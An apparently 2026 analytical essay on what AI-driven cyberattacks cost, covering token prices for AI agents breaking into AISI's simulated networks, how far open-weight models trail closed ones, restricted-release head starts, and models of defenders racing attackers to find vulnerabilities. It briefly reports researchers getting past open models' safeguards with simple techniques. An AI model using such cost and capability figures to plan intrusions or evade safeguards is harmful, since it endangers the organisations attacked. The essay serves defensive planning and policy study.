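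The last column assumes that every run used its full 100 million tokens, so the true figures are lower. With only ten attempts per model, the difference between six successes and seven is too small to be meaningful, and even the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The rise in the average number of steps is firmer evidence of progress. By July the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

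### What a run costs in dollars

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig put the price of one attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500. Three months later, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported prices for other models that were less than a hundredth of that. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively.

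Most of the difference comes from how Breunig priced the tokens. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) points out that $125 per million was Mythos Preview's price for output, the text a model writes. Input, the text it reads, cost $25 per million. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens covers both, and agents read far more than they write because the model rereads most of the record of its work at every step.

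Even the input price is too high for most of those tokens. Providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed and the provider has stored, known as cached input. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of agents working on fixed budgets, counts a cached token as a tenth of a fresh one. Opus 4.6 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100 million fresh input tokens would come to $500, so a bill of $85 implies that most of the input was cached. One mix that fits is 96.7 million cached tokens, 2.3 million fresh ones and 1 million tokens of output:

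96.7 × $0.50 + 2.3 × $5 + 1 × $25 ≈ $85

The $85 estimate holds for Opus, but Mythos Preview's list prices were five times as high, so the same mix of tokens would have cost about $425. Crosley's arithmetic also gives a few hundred dollars. AISI has not published the actual bill, which would be higher if Mythos Preview wrote more than Opus, but it would reach $12,500 only if every token were an output token. Breunig's argument about outspending attackers doesn't depend on the price, since cheaper tokens are cheaper for both sides, but the lower price greatly increases the number of people who could afford to attack.

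A run on "The Last Ones" cost $425, and three in ten succeeded in April, so a completed attack cost about $1,400 on average. At six successes in ten, the average was about $710. An attacker who would accept an even chance of success could have paid for just two runs in April, at $850, since two attempts at 30% give a 51% chance of at least one success. This gives a usable figure for A for this simulated network, though it covers only the cost of tokens.

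A low price per run does not guarantee a low price per successful attack. None of the four models in AISI's price comparison had completed the range, so they had no finite cost per success on it, even at $1.19 a run. DeepSeek V4-Pro is much cheaper on easier work. On tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices for this comparison but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts.

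### Prices for attacks that succeeded

In December 2026 AISI released results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that represents a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it without the kind of route for attackers it had deliberately left in "The Last Ones", and added stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their misuse safeguards switched off, broke in on every completed run.

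The runs were inexpensive. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time or tokens.

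When every run succeeds, the cost per success is the average cost of a run. The median is a reasonable estimate of that average unless a few runs were very expensive. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence, which would raise the cost per success from $168 to about $215. Both figures are in the hundreds of dollars, like the estimate for Mythos Preview, but they come from completed attacks on a better-protected network.

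Many news reports led with a price of $50, but that was the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords but started in much the same position as an intruder who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. The $168 is therefore a price for spreading through a small network from within.

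It may not yet be possible to estimate how much compute an attack on a harder target would take. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests against real software and hardware, in which the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "elite". A defender whose systems resemble the elite targets can learn from these trials only that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed within the budgets Irregular used.

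### How quickly the estimates go out of date

Most companies' networks don't resemble any of AISI's test networks, but the cost of an untested attack can be estimated from how long it would take a skilled person. AISI's July analysis compared human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI puts a week's work in the billions. At the Opus rate of $0.85 per million tokens, an hour of expert work costs an attacker a few dollars and a week of it perhaps a thousand or more. The minimum of 30 million tokens for "The Last Ones", a 20-hour job for a person, fits this pattern. Token use varies widely between tasks, so the method gives an order of magnitude at best, and it works only for tasks the model can complete.

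AISI measures that reach as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, at 80% reliability, was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow 2.8 times in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one.

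Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. AISI could not say by how much, because the models solved nearly all of its longest tasks and only six tasks took a person eight hours or more. Leaving out any one earlier model keeps the 4.7-month doubling time estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research independently estimated a slightly longer doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

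These estimates also depend on how many tokens the testers let the models use. AISI set a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare new models with old ones. Raising the limit to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from about two hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, with a doubling every 40 to 50 days, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. That pace may not last, but a defender who relies on a six-month-old estimate of A could be badly wrong, particularly if it comes from tests with low token limits.

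### What token prices leave out

Tokens are one part of an attacker's bill. A fuller estimate is

A = F + (c + h) / p

where F is what the attacker pays once for the whole campaign, c is the token cost of an attempt, h is the cost of human work on it, and p is the chance that it succeeds. F includes getting into the network in the first place, since "The Last Ones" begins after that point and Zero Energy in effect did too. It also includes infrastructure, such as servers and accounts that investigators can't trace to the attacker.

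Suppose F is $3,000, human work costs nothing, and each attempt costs $168 in tokens and always succeeds. Tokens then make up about 5% of the total, and halving their price saves the attacker less than 3%. Once tokens are this cheap, the other costs largely determine A, and AI lowers those costs only where an agent can also do the work behind them.

Simple attacks now seem to require far less human labor. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the hacking challenges from an earlier trial, in which most people had struggled even with a chatbot's help. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it no expert guidance and stepped in mainly when a process stopped responding.

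Attackers may also pay less than list price for tokens. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that open-weight models and illegal resellers of model access were lowering attackers' costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Calculating A from official prices could therefore overestimate the token bill, though by the arithmetic above this may change the total very little.

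The risk of detection is harder to express in compute, and it can change which kind of run an attacker should prefer. Suppose each attempt on a live network carries a 10% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker using short runs that succeed 5% of the time gets in before being noticed only one time in three, compared with three times in four for long runs that succeed 30% of the time. The short runs still need fewer tokens, but most campaigns that use them end in discovery. Long runs lose some of this advantage if they are easier to notice. An attacker who searches a copy of the software on a private machine avoids this risk, because no defender is watching.

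Neither of AISI's networks had a security team that could respond, and "The Last Ones" had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the prices are for attacks that no one tried to stop. AISI also tested its agents on a copy of its own research platform, where one model found a five-step attack path for under £150 in tokens, according to Crosley. The copy is closer to a real target, but AISI was looking for weaknesses to fix and had no reason to avoid detection.

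### What exploits sell for

Another way to check these costs is to look at what exploit brokers pay for working attacks, which they sell mainly to governments. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites the prices that the broker Crowdfense offered in 2024 for zero-days, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an attack on an iPhone, up to $5 million for Android, and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser.

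The AI figures are thousands of times lower. Xiao and colleagues paid about $2,000 for each working Windows exploit. In September 2026, according to Crosley, Anthropic had a small open-weight model build a working attack on Chrome, which used $20.40 in tokens and took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. But both projects started from flaws that the vendors had already patched, so the results work only on unpatched machines. A broker's customers pay for an exclusive attack that works reliably and quietly on fully updated devices.

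Pesoli and colleagues argue that the cost of producing an exploit doesn't alone determine its price. The price also depends on what the exploit is worth to the buyer, how many others exist, and the seller's legal risks. Cheaper production should eventually push prices down by increasing supply, but better-protected products push them up, as they did in the years before 2024. Crowdfense's list predates all the models in AISI's price comparisons, so it can't show which effect is stronger now.

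A more recent figure comes from defenders' payments. Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million for reporting flaws in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. Because this is a total, the increase could reflect more reports, higher rewards or both. The figure is weak evidence of what an attacker would pay for one exploit.

Broker prices are still useful as an upper limit. An attacker who can buy a Chrome exploit for $3 million has no reason to spend $10 million on tokens searching for one. Once a search costs less than $3 million, the cost of the search becomes the cost of getting the exploit. Most attackers don't need to buy or search for a new exploit. Verizon figures cited by Pesoli and colleagues show that intruders got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, with stolen or misused passwords in 22%, and by phishing in 16%. Because A is the cost of the cheapest attack that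 works, a company with weak passwords can have a very low A even if a new exploit for its software would cost millions.

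## Adjusting for better models and earlier access

When AISI tested models on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in for about $168 a run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Matching an attacker's token budget is therefore not enough. A defender also needs to know which models attackers can get, and how much earlier the defender gets equally capable ones.

### How far open-weight models trail

Attackers who can't get an account with an AI company, or don't want one, can run open-weight models. In July 2026 AISI found that the best of these performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the test network "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gives the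 network result less weight because it has few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a model with a lead of four to seven months can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

The gap was much wider for some skills. Also in July, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to write working exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The highest goal was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the leading US models achieved it for 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi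 K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the poor exploit results may come from how Kimi K3 was trained. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so copied outputs would pass on little of that skill. This may explain Kimi K3's results, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2, which trailed less in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 similar to a December 2025 model overall and to a February 2026 model in hacking.

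Sources disagree about how much Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because it considered the model so capable at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The research group Epoch AI rates GLM-5.3 lower. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which, counting back from August, means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according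 to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones. Epoch AI's figure draws on many benchmarks and probably better reflects GLM-5.3's average ability, though the model could match Mythos Preview at some kinds of exploit.

The latest comparison, from December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, while Mythos 5 dates from June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for three new networks. On the easiest, which had antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the model started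 outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Neither broke into the third, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts. AISI concludes that open models' lag has broadly held, although they can now do considerably more than they could in July.

A successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the cost per success was about $140 on the easiest network and $420 on the harder version. The true figures may be higher, since a failing run could continue to the limit of 200 million tokens.

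AISI did not test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro builds exploits, and the model may be weaker at that than at moving through networks. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights.

### The size of the Mythos jump

A steady lag is easier to plan for than a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to see whether Mythos Preview was such a jump. The best scores had risen along a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3–13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1–5 months). Some early comparisons found the two models about equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both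 models scored close to the maximum on the tests then available.

Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw. Epoch AI had no benchmark for finding flaws that was hard enough to distinguish the best models, so it counted published vulnerabilities at 21 organizations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a much bigger budget. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

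Results from curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, support that doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. One library that earlier tools had already searched can't settle the matter, but a large advance in discovery should have been visible in such a target. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploitation, while its advantage in discovery came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

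This difference helps defenders somewhat. A defender can repair a flaw without building an exploit for it, so an older model with a larger budget may do much of the defender's work, though people would have to do more checking. An attacker also needs the exploit, and a weaker model is a greater handicap in building one.

Open models caught up with Mythos Preview faster than the earlier trend implied. If they had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about seven months after Mythos Preview, and the model performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Epoch AI rates modestly above Mythos Preview. This comparison is rough because AISI tested attacks on networks, while Epoch AI's index mostly reflects exploits.

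### How restricted release creates a head start

A company that gives its best model only to selected defenders lets them find and repair flaws before attackers have a model as good. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, whose partners, according to Fasano and colleagues, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. How much time a particular defender gains is

usable head start = time until attackers have an equal model − wait for access − time to repair and install

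If GLM-5.3 was the first open model as good as Mythos Preview, the whole period was less than five months. A partner that had access from the first day and needed a month for repairs had nearly four months to search. An organization that waited two months for access and also needed a month for repairs had less than two months to search. One that never got access benefited only from repairs others made on its behalf.

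*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. The partners whose reports Epoch AI reviewed include Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks. Millions of people and businesses use these companies' products and benefit from the patches. But a hospital's own booking system or a manufacturer's in-house code doesn't benefit, because nobody else has a reason to search it for flaws.

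OpenAI admits more kinds of applicants but limits how they may use the model. It set up three levels of access for GPT-5.5, starting with an ordinary version that had standard safeguards. Verified defenders could get a version with more precise safeguards for work such as reviewing code and testing patches. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, refused the fewest requests and required stronger verification. Individuals and organizations can both apply, but OpenAI reviews each request and does not approve all of them. Approved users may use their access only for internal security work, not to run products for customers. A security firm therefore can't use this access to build a service for small businesses that have no security staff.

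OpenAI now runs the program under the name Daybreak. Among other factors, it considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This is a sensible way to ration access because one repair to a popular library protects everyone who installs it, but it also gives small companies low priority. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made this complaint when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

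Defenders can also lose a head start when they publish fixes, because attackers can use the fixes to build exploits before users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, and Ament and colleagues put the compute cost at about $1,000.

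### Refusals, stolen access and state attackers

Safeguards meant to keep attackers from using the better model also limit what defenders can do with it. A researcher often has to reproduce a known vulnerability to repair it, and The Decoder notes that standard filters can block that request because it looks like an attack. The OpenAI support page for Daybreak includes help with unexpected safety messages, so approval doesn't entirely remove the problem. A defender with a better model that refuses one task in five may still get less done than an attacker with a weaker model that never refuses.

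Open-weight models give defenders a way around this. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article includes the objection that a hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both points are fair, and the second is mainly about how quickly an organization can act on a model's output.

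Open models do much less to stop attackers. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, even without such techniques. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals have more to gain from a fairly good model they can run in private than from a restricted frontier model. This seems right for attacks on poorly defended companies. GLM-5.2 may be enough to attack a business that has left known flaws unpatched, so a head start measured against Mythos Preview is a poor measure of that business's risk.

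An attacker who steals a trusted defender's account immediately gets the better model, with most refusals already switched off. OpenAI asks organizations with trusted access to use phishing-resistant logins or confirm that they already do. This suggests that it takes the risk seriously, but there are no good public figures on how often such thefts succeed. A provider can close a stolen or resold account once it notices the misuse, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. Companies may also get around restrictions on chips. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls.

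The published lag is least reliable for states. A government that works closely with an AI company could use a model before its release and without the limits added for the public. Moonshot must have had a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at writing exploits than the one it released, since it measured that ability before reducing it. No public evidence shows that any government used that version. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and is repeating other people's reports, so the claim needs caution. A ministry that expects attacks from a major power should assume no head start, while a retailer worried about criminals can reasonably plan on a few months.

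### Whether rising costs favor rich attackers

A defender with access to the best model may still be unable to afford to run it enough. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the most powerful AI abilities need more and more computation to run. A defender has to protect everything, while an attacker can use the same model on a few valuable targets. If costs keep rising, defenders won't be able to apply the best models across all their systems, and well-funded attackers will gain.

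Suppose a thorough search of one system costs k and a company has N systems. The company pays N × k to search them all, while an attacker who picks one pays k. The company pays N times as much as the attacker whatever the price, but a higher price means its budget covers fewer systems. A company with 500 systems and $1 million could search all of them for $84,000 if each search cost $168. At $20,000 each, it could search only 50, and an attacker with $20,000 could search one of the other 450.

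Prices since 2025 have mostly been on the affordable side of that example. On Zero Energy, the median cost of a run fell by more than half between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. New models can be expensive at release, as Mythos Preview was, but the cost of a given task can drop within months. Cheap runs also help poorly funded attackers, a different danger from the one CNAS describes.

The CNAS argument is weaker for widely used software for two other reasons. Thousands of companies run the same browser or library, so one search can serve all of them, and programs like Glasswing pay for part of the search. Neither reason applies to custom code or to a particular company's network setup. In those cases the argument holds whenever a search is expensive, and it could become more important as models take on longer work.

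### When extra tokens can replace a better model

A weaker model can compensate with repeated attempts only if it sometimes succeeds. The July results on "The Last Ones" show how much this matters.

| Model | Completed attacks | Runs needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 7 of 10 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 29 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | Unknown |

These figures are rough because they treat the observed rates as exact and the runs as independent. Kimi K3 needs about ten times as many runs as the best closed model, so using it saves an attacker money only if each run costs less than about a tenth as much. Among other open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI about a seventieth as much per run as Opus, but GLM-5.2 cost more than half as much.

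Ten failed runs are too few to determine GLM-5.2's success rate. If the rate is 1%, an attacker needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would cost nearly $14,000 at $46 each. If the rate is zero, more runs won't help, as antirez argues about models that can't understand a flaw.

For work made up of many different tasks, the average success rate is more useful. If each doubling of the token budget adds 5.4 percentage points, as in AISI's example, a model that scores 20 points below a rival would need nearly four doublings, or about 13 times as many tokens, to match it. It might never catch up if the rival's budget also grows, because newer models gain more from large budgets.

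A defender can test whether extra tokens can replace a better model by trying the weaker model on tasks like the real one and doubling its budget several times. The substitution works as long as the weaker model succeeds at least occasionally, its lower price makes up for the extra attempts, and a failed attempt does no harm. If several doublings add no successes, or if one failure would alert the other side, the defender needs either a better model or an easier task. Attackers make the task easier by starting from a published patch, and defenders can make theirs easier by giving the model source code and design documents that outsiders don't have.

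## Estimating the chance that the defender finds the vulnerability first

A defender with more tokens, a better model or an earlier start can find vulnerabilities faster than an attacker, but may still miss the one the attacker finds. How often that happens depends on how much faster the defender searches, how many vulnerabilities the software has, and whether the two sides tend to find the same ones.

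### A lone attacker against a national testing effort

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave the best-known example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined that Windows 2000 had a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian's job is to stop him. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and reports from allied governments, which together give him ten million hours of testing a year, or 10,000 times as much as Paddy.

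According to Anderson, after a year the attacker, Paddy, has found one bug and the defender, Brian, has found 100,000, but the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10%. Brian's figures are ten times too high. Anderson assumes a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, so random testing finds one bug every thousand hours. Paddy's thousand hours therefore yield one bug, as Anderson says, but Brian's ten million hours yield 10,000, which is 1% of the total. Brian would need 100 million hours to find 100,000 bugs and have a 10% chance of finding Paddy's.

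The slip makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is. He expects Brian to find Paddy's bug within ten years, but the stated inputs give Brian only about a 10% chance of doing so. Anderson's follow-up, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, uses the same million bugs and gives the defender a million hours in total, so the defender has about a 0.1% chance of having found the attacker's bug.

### The general case

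Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities, all equally hard to find. Both sides search at random and independently, and the defender searches k times as fast. Let r be the attacker's chance per hour of finding any particular vulnerability. The attacker makes a first find at a rate of N × r, because any of the N will do. The defender has to find that same vulnerability, which happens at a rate of k × r. The chance that the defender gets to it first is the defender's share of the two rates combined:

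k × r / (N × r + k × r) = k / (N + k)

At parity k is 1, so the chance is 1 / (N + 1).

| Vulnerabilities | Defender at parity | Defender 100 times as fast | Defender 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Anderson's example is in the last cell of the table. The defender has to search N times as fast as the attacker for an even chance of finding the vulnerability first, and 19N times as fast for a 95% chance.

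The defender is much more likely to be first to find a specific vulnerability chosen in advance. That chance is k / (k + 1), which is 50% at parity regardless of how many other vulnerabilities the program contains. If an attacker and a defender at parity searched a program with 100 vulnerabilities until they had found them all, each would be first to find about 50, but the attacker would still have an advantage because it may need only one.

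The formula doesn't contain r, so a new tool that makes every vulnerability ten times easier to find doesn't change the defender's chance if both sides have it. The attacker's first find does come ten times sooner. Anderson similarly concluded that hiding source code slows attackers and defenders equally in an idealized model.

Anderson considered three ways the defender's odds might improve, all of which reduce N, the number of bugs to be found. In one, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. This lowers N to 10,000 and raises the chance that Brian, the defender, finds the bug first to 50%, but mainly because Paddy, the attacker, now needs about a century to find anything useful alone. Anderson replied that Paddy could recruit 100 volunteers, which would cut k, Brian's advantage in testing hours, from 10,000 to 100 and return his chance to 1%. In 2001, recruiting 100 skilled testers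 was a serious obstacle for a criminal or terrorist group. An attacker with AI agents can pay for the extra hours instead.

A single fix, such as a new compiler, could also remove a whole class of bugs. If it prevented half of all bugs, Brian's chance in the original example would rise only from 1% to 2%. Shrinking the part of the system on which security depends would raise it much further. If that part had only 100 vulnerabilities, his chance would be 99%. Anderson thought such a small core unlikely because it would make applications harder to develop.

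### When some vulnerabilities are easier to find

Real vulnerabilities vary in how hard they are to find, which can help or hurt the defender. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities, and ten easy ones account for 90% of what a searcher finds. If the same ten are easy for both sides, the attacker's first find is probably one of them, and the defender has probably found it too. If a different ten are easy for each side, the defender spends most of its effort on vulnerabilities the attacker is unlikely to use.

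| What each side finds easy | Defender at parity | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 equally | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| The same ten | 7% | 43% | 82% |
| A different ten | 0.2% | 2% | 11% |

A defender who searches a hundred times as fast as the attacker has an 82% chance of finding the vulnerability first if the two sides search in similar ways, but only an 11% chance if they don't. The similarity of the searches can therefore matter as much as a large difference in budgets.

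Different testers seem to find different bugs. Anderson calls it well known that one person can test a program until it appears very reliable, and a second tester then quickly finds more bugs. He also notes that volunteers are unlikely to study the smartcard drivers in Linux as closely as a hostile government might. A defender with a large overall advantage may therefore have none in neglected code. Copy Fail had been in such code for more than eight years.

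Unequal difficulty also slows the rate at which software improves. If all vulnerabilities were equally hard to find, testing and repair would reduce the rate of new finds exponentially. With a wide mix of easy and hard ones, Anderson shows that the rate after t hours falls only as

K / t

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Halving the rate takes as much testing again as everyone has done so far. Adding up K / t over time gives a total that grows with the logarithm of t, so each doubling of the testing effort adds about 0.7 × K new finds. The first doubling, from one hour to two, is cheap. The twentieth takes more than 500,000 hours.

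### Whether the supply runs out

If the number of vulnerabilities falls as defenders repair them, the defender's chance improves even at parity. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned whether the number does fall. He compared a vulnerability found by a researcher with no interest in attacking anyone with one found by an attacker, who exploits it in secret until somebody else discloses it. If attackers were unlikely to find the researcher's vulnerability themselves, publishing it mostly helps them, because they can use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

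The search is still worthwhile if it depletes the program's supply of vulnerabilities. Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in records of published vulnerabilities and could not rule out that the rate of discovery in a given program stayed constant for years.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found clearer signs in 2006. They studied 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years and separated the original code from later additions. The original code contained 62% of the reported vulnerabilities, and the rate of reports about it fell significantly. The fall was slow, though, and half of the vulnerabilities eventually reported in that code went unreported for at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers take unusual care over security, so other software may improve more slowly. Two decades after the study, Anthropic's agent still found a flaw in OpenBSD that dated from 1998.

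Studies of rediscovery measure the race directly by counting how often one party finds a vulnerability that another already knows. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) of the research institute RAND examined more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that their holders had kept secret. The exploits remained useful for almost seven years on average, and outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a typical stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that a second party independently finds 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year.

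The two results are compatible because the samples differ. RAND's exploits came from specialists who had reason to look for vulnerabilities nobody else would find and to keep the ones that lasted. The other sample consisted of vulnerabilities that people reported to vendors, and many vendors pay for reports, which draws many people to search the same code. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of a defender's chances against a skilled state attacker, and the higher one against an ordinary criminal. At either rate, defenders would in a year find only one or two of every ten vulnerabilities an attacker keeps secret.

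Both studies predate AI agents, which should raise these rates by searching faster. If defenders searched ten times as fast and nothing else changed, an annual rate of 5.7% would become 44%, and 15% would become 80%. The actual increase would be smaller, because the vulnerabilities that survive longest are the hardest to find.

### The rising price of new finds

Researchers can measure search effort more directly with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated larger fleets of machines by rescaling the recorded times, so a flaw that one machine found after 32 minutes counts as one that 32 machines would find after one minute. This assumes that machines share their discoveries instantly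 and without overhead, so actual fleets would do somewhat worse.

The number of new vulnerabilities found rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of machines doubled. If finding each additional vulnerability in the same time takes twice as many machines, finding ten more takes about a thousand times as many machines. Finding known vulnerabilities again takes far less compute, since twice as many machines find the same ones in half the time. Anderson's rate of K / t also implies this logarithmic growth, and AISI's hacking agents showed a similar pattern as their token budgets increased.

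Böhme and Falk apply this to an example in which Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five new critical ones. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer on 5 million machines. Böhme and Falk put the attacker's chance of finding an unknown critical bug at about 15% or less, but their law suggests a higher figure. Five bugs for a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 per doubling, so an attacker with twice Google's machines would have a roughly even chance of finding at least one. The 15% would fit if Google had found only one bug with the hundredfold increase.

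An even chance of success hardly justifies running 5 million machines for a month. A defender who searches first and repairs what it finds therefore leaves the attacker with the flaws that take the most computation to find. This advantage disappears if the attacker uses a different method. Mozilla's list of flaws that AI found in Firefox includes one that fuzzers had missed for years and others that were 15 and 20 years old. Years of fuzzing had made it harder to find more flaws by fuzzing, but not by using a model that reads code.

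### How growing investment shifts the advantage

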